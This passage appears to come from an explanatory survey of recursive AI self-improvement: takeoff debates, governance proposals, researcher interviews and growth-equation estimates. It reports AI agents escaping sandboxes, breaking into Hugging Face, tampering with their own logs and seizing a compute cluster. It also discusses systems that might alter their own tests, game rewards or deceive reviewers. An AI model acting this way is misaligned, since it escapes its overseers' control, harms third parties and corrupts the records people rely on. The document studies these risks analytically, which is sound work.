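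His explanation is that each improvement moves the bottleneck somewhere else. With more researchers, people spend more time keeping up with one another. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments are the expensive ones. He expects a self-improving AI to face the same kind of obstacles, though he called this an intuition, not a proof.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, since every new scientist has to start from scratch, while software can be copied with everything it has learned. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their experiments, and guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster. He also pointed to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages.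 But Chollet used a different measure, and economic output can grow exponentially while important discoveries arrive at a steady rate.

The history of science is not enough to predict how fast a self-improving system would progress. Suppose each advance takes twice as much research as the one before. If a field doubles its workforce every 20 years, it makes one advance every 20 years, so its progress is linear even though its workforce grows exponentially. If an AI system does the research, each advance also adds to its research capacity, and progress speeds up only if that capacity more than doubles each time. Chollet's evidence covers how fast research gets harder, but not how much a gain in AI adds to the ability to do research.

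Early in the development of language models, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* used scaling laws to assess whether a rapid takeoff was likely. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with more data and computing power. The improvements shrink as models grow, so the essay concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff. It left open whether AI could cause one by finding better algorithms, which AI had rarely done at the time.

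### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Every improvement loop depends on an evaluator, which in recent years has often been an automatic check. Developers have a model write code or solve mathematics problems, a program marks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Salvaggio accepts that this has made models much better at such tasks and that, within AI research, it helps most with code. But it doesn't follow that the models are getting better at the parts of research that no program can mark.

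Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. Using many agents doesn't solve this if they are all copies of one model, because they tend to settle on the same ideas.

The main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to design experiments to answer the questions, run them and interpret the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. According to Salvaggio, the agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had clearly failed.

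The microphone comparison fits a system whose only input is its own output. A system that runs experiments gets new information from outside. Even AlphaGo Zero, which played only against itself, kept improving because the rules of Go gave it a reliable score. AI research has some reliable scores too, such as how long a training run takes to reach a given accuracy. Salvaggio's objection is more serious for decisions such as which question to study or when to give up on an idea. The study shows that the agents it tested were bad at these decisions, but it doesn't show whether later agents will be.

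A dedicated project can also leave such decisions to its staff. The "self" that improves would then be the whole company. Its gains could still build on one another, but only as fast as the staff could make those decisions.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about what will happen as these projects continue.

| | One project pulls away | Many companies speed up together | The loop fades |
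|---|---|---|---|
| Time between gains of the same size | Gets shorter and shorter within one project | Gets shorter at several companies at about the same time | Gets longer unless people add staff or computing power |
| Gap between the best system and its rivals | Keeps growing | Stays fairly small | Doesn't grow because of self-improvement |
| Before any takeoff | Perhaps little outward sign | AI in wide use already speeds up research and the economy | Early gains that level off |
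| Research decisions that no program can check | One system learns to make them well | Systems get better at them gradually | Systems continue to need people for them |

A burst of rapid progress is consistent with all three views, so METR's estimate that Anthropic is now advancing about twice as fast as before doesn't show which is right. A second doubling without a matching increase in staff and computing power would be more informative, because it would be hard to explain if Chollet is right. If several laboratories sped up this way at about the same time, that would support Christiano over Yudkowsky.

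Results from the dedicated projects will be harder to interpret. If one levels off, this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects a system to level off many times before it crosses the threshold. Very quick improvement from a weak starting point is what Christiano would expect of a project that is catching up. The clearest evidence that a project was pulling away would be that it overtook the systems the leading laboratories use internally and then kept extending its lead.

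## The case for and against overseeing self-improvement experiments

Governments have to decide whether to oversee self-improvement experiments before anyone knows which of these views is right. Many safety rules apply when a company sells a product, but a self-improving system may do its most important work long before that. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. Their co-authors include OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

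### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the incident to its tests. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a safety check at release would not have covered it.

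The incident is evidence that a leading company can lose control of an experiment without noticing. It is not evidence of a takeoff, because the agents were taking tests rather than designing their successors, and no gain in ability led to another. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, add that the agents took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. Their account suggests that a self-improving system with that kind of access might be able to change the tests that decide which of its changes to keep, though nobody has reported that happening in a self-improvement loop.

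Such risks fall mostly on people other than those who choose to run the experiment. Economists call this an externality. Suppose a company worth $20 billion plans an experiment that should add $1 billion to its value but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The average damage is $5 billion, five times the gain. But the company can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the risk costs its owners only $20 million on average, and they go ahead. The threat of lawsuits doesn't change this much, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

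The numbers are invented, and the result depends on a probability that nobody can calculate. Outsiders would also share in the benefits. If the experiment led to new medicines, the company would collect only part of their value, so an unregulated market could produce either too little of this research or too much.

Some mistakes would also be hard to undo. A company can withdraw a product, but Chan and colleagues worry about systems that keep running outside their operators' machines and about flawed systems that pass on their flaws to their successors. Speed would make this worse, because if AI progress became ten times as fast, a six-month public consultation would cover five years of progress at today's pace. If a loop had not spread, its owners could still stop it by cutting off its computing power, provided they were willing to.

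Competition gives AI laboratories a reason not to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other, yet each gains by going faster whatever the other does. A rule that binds both would solve this, provided they do prefer to slow down together and the rule covers every serious competitor.

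### Reactors and engineered viruses

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared the point where AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical with "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparison supports oversight of experiments, since Fermi's team built its reactor in the middle of Chicago and the neighbours had no say. Today regulators license a nuclear plant before it starts up, and in the United States they station inspectors there. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly place independent auditors inside some AI companies.

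But nuclear reactors are much better understood than self-improving systems. Physicists can track k, the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, by counting neutrons as the control rods come out. Operators deliberately cross k = 1 every time they start a reactor, and then hold k at 1. Nobody knows how to hold a self-improving system at its threshold, or whether it would stay there. Control rods also don't have to contain anything that searches for a way around them, whereas OpenAI's agents found ways around the barriers between them.

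Gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other microbes new abilities, is a closer parallel in one respect, because the danger comes from the experiment itself. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. It resumed funding in 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals.

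That comparison has problems too. A reviewer can ask whether an experiment might make a known virus spread more easily, but most changes in a self-improvement loop are things like a better file search, which may not look dangerous on their own. The American pause worked through public grants, while companies such as Recursive and OpenAI run on private money, so a government would need a new law or a voluntary agreement to pause their experiments. Stopping a few flu experiments also left the rest of biology alone, but the leading AI laboratories now use AI in nearly all their research, so a similar pause would be harder to confine.

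Both cases show that a society can reasonably oversee an experiment before it leads to a product. They can't show how likely a self-improving system is to cause a disaster, which largely determines how strict the rules should be.

### Prohibition

A ban avoids the need to measure how close a system is to the threshold. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which presents a treaty proposal, argues that nobody knows where the threshold is, so stopping soon is safer than continuing up to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that people who don't fear losing control of AI might still support a halt, because it would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful systems.

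The best-known red line comes from a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing in March 2024. According to the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), AI systems should be able to copy or improve themselves only with "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company couldn't avoid it by calling the next version a different model. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

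This bans only improvement without human approval and help, though people often call it a ban on self-improvement. If Recursive's staff approve a change and help to make it, they seem to comply. The statement doesn't specify how much help is enough, but it does describe how to enforce the ban. Governments would register large models and training runs, developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the line, and countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets.

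*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, goes further. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, first through national laws and then through international institutions. One of its conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". *Critique of The Narrow Path* (starship006, 2024) explains that the plan would bar AI systems from a major role in improving AI but let them write trivial functions or correct typos. This is meant to keep the feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise. A ban would also stop the fastest scaffold loops, which a limit on large training runs would not cover.

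The critic's main objection is that nobody can draw a workable line between major and minor help. Code that searches for good training settings may be trivial to write, yet it directly improves the next model. The plan's authors replied that the rule concerns systems found by mathematical optimisation, such as neural networks, and does not cover code written by people. That narrows the rule, but it still applies to every language model. In 2024 it would mostly have prevented practices that had not yet begun. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the rule would force the leading laboratories to give up much of how they work.

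A ban in one country might only move the work elsewhere, as *Keep the Future Human* points out, so supporters of a ban want an international one. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever rejected the idea in 2023, arguing in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but enforcement is a real problem because a scaffold experiment may need only a few rented computers, which would make it much easier to hide than a training run on 100,000 chips.

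### A person's approval for every round

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman suggested a milder rule. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that, beyond a certain point, governments could make self-improving software "require human intervention to move forward on each iteration". They could also require developers to keep such software on computers with no outside connection and to let third parties review parts of the code. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to explain how they worked. Altman especially thanked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for reading drafts.

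Requiring approval limits the speed of self-improvement, because a system can't improve faster than people review its changes. With one review meeting a day, the process in the earlier reactor calculation would take almost two years to double instead of half a day. Reviewers might also catch an improvement that came from cheating on a test.

How much work it takes to approve changes depends on what the system is changing. A project that trains a new model every four months needs only three approvals a year, but an agent that rewrites its scaffold every half hour needs 48 a day. A team could check that many changes only briefly, and people would probably stop reading closely after a few hundred harmless ones. A rule that required approval only for changes to the model's weights or to its tests would be easier to follow, though many small scaffold changes could still add up to a large one.

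Altman doubted that his safeguards would work against anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". A capable system might persuade the reviewer or hide what a change does. He thought the rule was worth trying anyway.

Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, think that keeping people involved would speed up AI research as well as make it safer. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* proposes that developers train AI systems to do research together with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments. If they are right, companies would keep their researchers involved without any law requiring it, but if research goes faster without people, competition will push companies to leave them out.

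*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends lighter oversight than approving every round. Among other things, it recommends that developers keep a thorough understanding of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does the work, and that they be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. These measures would let a fast loop keep running but give its owners a better chance of noticing when it went wrong.

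### An option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after news of the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automated research could speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

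The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir posted that day as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison. They included Amodei, Clark and several other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

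Mowshowitz relays a rough count of signatures by company from the evening of 28 July, with employee numbers taken from LinkedIn. Anthropic had 546 signatures, from about 10% of its employees. OpenAI had 350, from about 3%, and Google DeepMind had 199, from about 2%.

The percentages are too low to show what most employees think. Those who didn't sign didn't necessarily disagree, since many do no research and some may not have seen the letter in its first day. The number of senior scientists who signed is more striking, because their companies would be the ones slowing down.

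The case for preparing an option to slow AI development is that people can support it even if they disagree about the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether anyone would ever need to slow down, because he thought it negligent not to have a plan for it. An agreement between rivals takes time to negotiate, and each side needs a way to check that the others are keeping to it. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said that companies that agree to limit their work may break antitrust law, so they need the government's help even if they all want the same thing.

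Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered the letter too soft. Its signatories ask for time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but he thought neither would restrain a system that was really improving itself. He also objected to the opening mention of AI's benefits, given how many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought so many people had signed because the wording was vague.

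The same vagueness postpones the hard decisions. The Institute for Progress suggests one approach, in which the government would work out in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. AI could still progress much faster than it does today. This version of pacing needs a measurable threshold and a government able to act on it quickly, and neither exists yet.

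### Visibility first

Chan and colleagues want governments to learn more before deciding how much oversight to impose. They suggest requiring companies to give governments and auditors standard reports on how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, and how people supervise them. This would apply to companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or pass a set level of ability. It could include a small dedicated project whose system was good at research but poor at everything else. They also discuss stronger measures, such as independent tests before internal use and limits on how much a system's abilities may increase in a given period.

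Reporting to the government is useful under all three views of self-improvement. If a system's self-improvement is slowing, reports would show longer gaps between gains, and the government could leave it alone. If several laboratories are speeding up together, the government would find out sooner. Reports would also cost companies far less than a halt.

The Institute for Progress also puts transparency first, but would require less by law. It asks companies to publish their technical measurements voluntarily. The law would require them to disclose how they manage risk, what incidents they have had and how they want their models to behave, and it would protect whistleblowers. According to the institute, California's and New York's AI safety laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. The institute also wants a larger budget for the government's AI testing centre,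 which could then place staff inside the companies.

The institute chose its 23 recommendations partly because they would do little harm if automated research turned out to be safe. Some of them are hard to reconcile, though. One group is meant to extend America's lead over China so that the country has more time to manage the risks. A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that this seems to mean speeding up research that the government might later want to slow down. Better controls on chip exports could extend the lead without faster research at home, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate.

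A regulator who learns that each round of a project's self-improvement is taking less time still needs the authority to intervene. The regulator may have only days to act if Yudkowsky is right about takeoff speed, but would probably have months or years if Christiano is right, which would make it much less risky to learn more before acting.

### No special rules

The first argument against special rules is that they could delay life-saving treatments. Suppose automated research would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a rule delayed it by six months, 50,000 people would die who could have been saved, and they wouldn't know that the rule was responsible. Chan and colleagues accept that faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. The Institute for Progress answers that limiting automated AI research would free computing power for other science.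 That would help only if existing AI were capable enough to find the treatment.

Another objection is that rules in America would help China. Nolan describes this as a long-standing worry about any pause. Altman thought in 2015 that a little regulation wouldn't erase American companies' head start, but a six-month halt would use up a six-month lead. The Institute for Progress accepts that rules enforced only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage. It also says an international agreement today would need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections, so it wants to develop better ways of checking compliance.

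China's position isn't fixed, however. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but that is far from agreeing to accept inspectors.

Governments could also misuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues, who favour oversight, warn that a poorly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks the danger is already visible in how the leading company behaves. In a post that Willison quotes, he argues that a laboratory that wanted to slow self-improvement would stop using its best model for its own frontier research and give everyone else access to it. Howard would prefer not to slow self-improvement at all,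 and to open it up so that no single company gains too much power. Wider access would help rivals keep up, but it would also let many more people run unmonitored experiments.

Socher, whose company would be among the first affected by any such rule, argued on stage in December 2026 that self-improving AI faces physical limits. This was the first of his reasons reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Recursive CEO Richard Socher's 3 reasons self-improving AI won't end in apocalypse*. Even a robot factory that builds robots needs supplies, and self-improving software needs computing power. This argument answers stories about endless robots well, but it is weaker against a takeoff through better software, which could make some progress on computers that a company already has.

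Socher also said that Recursive controls its systems because its staff define the rewards and the environments in which the systems improve. But he gave an example of how this can go wrong. An AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score might create a million bots to call the service line and leave top ratings. If told to use real customers, it might give out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call. Socher expects the market to deal with such systems, because a company that has spent billions on an AI with the wrong goals will turn it off. That works when the owner notices the problem and is harmed by it, but in July Hugging Face noticed a problem before the system's owner did.

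His argument about a pause is better. If everyone slows down equally, he said, the company in front stays in front. In the earlier hypothetical race, a project improving twice as fast as the laboratory overtook it after about 20 months. If a rule made both take twice as long to double their capability, the project would need about 40 months. The laboratory would have an extra 20 months in the lead to sign up customers and hire the project's staff. A rule that bound only the most capable systems would help the project catch up, but it would leave a fast-improving newcomer unsupervised until late in the race.

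Salib, who doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, offers a different reason to avoid special rules. If a takeoff is less likely than people assume, regulators should put more of their effort into AI's other risks. This argument is weaker for projects dedicated to self-improvement, because they assign the research to their systems.

### What AI researchers told interviewers

Researchers who might build these systems disagree about how to govern them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the people worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

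Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason (raised in 18 interviews) was that it would make all the other risks worse. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, although 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth.

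The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of having truly new ideas. Both groups had explanations for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. They also said their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, while one academic said that raising it at a university could make you look like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Company researchers themselves mentioned that strong believers in rapid progress often leave universities to work at the companies.

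Participants were split on red lines, but almost all favoured transparency. One worried that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, would miss the real danger and that a vaguer one would be impossible to enforce. Another thought a line could be drawn too early, holding back useful work, or too late to be of any use. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since everyone can see what the rule is and whether it applies.

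Many also expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, which would make a release-only rule less useful. The paper's abstract puts the number at 17 of the 25, while the main text puts it at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. The difference may come from how Field and colleagues classified people who said it would depend on the company.

The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher developed the categories alone. The split between companies and universities is therefore a better guide to the arguments on each side than to how many people hold them. The interviews also took place almost a year before the Hugging Face incident and the letter, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

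## When self-improvement amplifies itself

Chan and colleagues apply an equation from the economics of innovation to AI research. The equation offers one way to examine the interviewees' technical doubts about explosive growth, since it expresses the self-amplification threshold as a comparison of two numbers that researchers can try to estimate.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for software quality, meaning how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing hardware. Let E stand for the amount of research labour, whether it comes from people or from AI. The speed at which A rises is then

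dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 40%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed group of researchers twice as long as the one before.

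While people do the research, E rises only when someone hires more of them. Under full automation, it rises with A. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI researcher and then finds a way to run each copy on half the computing power. It can now run 2,000 copies on the same machines, so A and E have both doubled. In symbols, E = kA, where k depends on how much hardware the company has. Putting kA in place of E gives

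dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the rise in A as a proportion of its current level:

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ equals β, A grows at a steady exponential rate. If λ is smaller, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

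In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define the threshold by how much research each doubling of software quality takes. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The amount of hardware affects the speed of the loop but not whether it accelerates. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that models produced on AI research tasks of up to eight hours. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. A workforce of that size would speed up research at once. In this model, a dedicated project with a hundredth of the hardware would be on the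 same side of the threshold but would start more slowly.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is less secure when an improvement makes the AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one somewhat cleverer researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion holds, but call this "potentially questionable". Ord adds that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence.

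### Ten times faster after 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

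Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, which is about how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

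If ideas instead become harder to find at a faster rate, so that β is 1.79 and r is 0.78, each doubling takes 31% longer than the last.

| Doubling of A | Months it takes if β = 1.01 (r = 1.39) | Months it takes if β = 1.79 (r = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 39 |
| All nine together | 17 | 151 |

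After eight months the gap is still small, with software about four times better in the accelerating case and three times better in the fading case. After 17 months, software is about 500 times better in the accelerating case but less than eight times better in the fading case.

The 17-month figure depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of any research team. Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates with an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They explain that there is too little data to estimate the two exponents well, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and almost four years with λ at 0.5.

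### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how much work went into a field with how much its software improved. Ho and Whitfill measured work by counting the papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured improvement by how much less computing power a system needed to reach the same performance. If models in 2025 need a third of the computing power that equally good models needed in 2024, software quality has tripled. They then estimated r using Bayesian statistics, which start from a broad range of possible values and give more weight to those that fit the data.

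The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues report wide 90% intervals for these estimates. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so they allow for either a strong acceleration or a quick fade. The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that progress was steady.

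They also tried a method that doesn't rely on counting papers. If software progress has been steady, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency for language models in general roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending, and staff the remaining third, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

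Eth and Davidson had concluded a few months earlier that r was probably above 1. They compared the growth in the number of researchers with the speed of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science. For example, OpenAI had found that running an image-recognition system in 2017 took as little as an eighteenth of the computing power needed to run an equally good one in 2012. Both this approach and the paper counts measure research by the size of a field, so their results are not fully independent.

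Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done on it doubles. They also expect full automation to bring a large one-off jump in speed, so their examples begin with a doubling that takes one month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows in the second case, software would still become about 30 times better in just under a year. A loop below the threshold could therefore cause a temporary takeoff if automation gave it a fast enough start.

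### Why the true value may be lower or higher

One reason to expect a lower r is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements give large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs when trained with a lot of computing power, but only slightly when trained with little. Chan and colleagues therefore expect r to be lower if the amount of hardware stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments limit research in proportion to what laboratories spend on them, r falls to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

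On the other hand, the estimates leave out much of the progress, because most of them cover only pretraining and ignore later training and better scaffolds. They also leave out some of the research. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers doesn't include that work. Research in universities has probably grown more slowly than research in companies, so including more university research would raise r, because the same progress would come from a smaller increase in effort.

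The number of researchers may also be the wrong thing to count. Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, a gain in capability could be worth far more than the model assumes. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly in the past, which would lower r.

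A deeper problem is that economists tested the growth equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but under full automation, research labour could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation also doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

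The value of r must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what any software can do on a given computer. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now help more than further analysis of old data. For instance, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare their progress. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues, more pessimistically, that experiments in the next year or two would use AI that can't yet do all the research. The returns to such AI would diminish even if later systems that could do all of it would set off an explosion.

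### When people still do part of the research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which a company's AI progress speeds up even if the company adds no staff or computing power. The condition doesn't require full automation.

Suppose A rises by 1%. This changes the speed of research in two ways. The next improvement usually becomes harder to find because the easiest ideas are gone, but sometimes it becomes easier because the company has more knowledge to build on. Better software also makes the AI more capable, so it finds improvements faster. If the two effects together raise the speed of research by more than 1%, the growth rate of A rises.

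In the growth equation, the direct effect of having more ideas is 1 − β, and under full automation the effect through AI is λ. Progress therefore accelerates when 1 − β + λ > 1, or equivalently when λ > β. If people still do part of the work, the effect through AI is smaller. For example, if 1% better software adds only 0.5% to the total research effort, the effect through AI is 0.5λ, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. With r at 1.39, as in the 17-month example, a 1% gain in software would have to add at least 0.72% to the research effort. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold while people still do some of the research.

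Cunningham and colleagues judge how close current systems are to self-accelerating progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They set the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. On these figures, progress accelerates by itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

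By one estimate, each additional point in Claude's score has made Anthropic's staff about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

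Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A gain on the tasks that people do also overstates the gain in research output, since research depends on other things. Both reasons suggest that the true value is below 9%. But 9% is an average, and the value of each point has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

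The 15% threshold is also uncertain. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.9, it drops to about 8%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. One estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, that algorithms improve tenfold a year, would lower the threshold to about 7%. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, the returns to that effort may be lower and the threshold higher.

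The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was still below the threshold in mid-2026, and it gives little idea of how far below. Chan and colleagues also write that current gains fall short but are probably getting closer. However, they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second estimate. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much improvements in AI speed up the search for better algorithms, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

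Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process from 50 units to 0.5, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Training is now about twice as efficient, but further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5 units. They think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

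A METR test of AI agents shows a similar pattern on a small scale. The agents had to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but made hardly any more progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, without improving as quickly at other work the economy needs. Outsiders who look for a takeoff in economic statistics might then miss it.

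### A reproduction number for one laboratory

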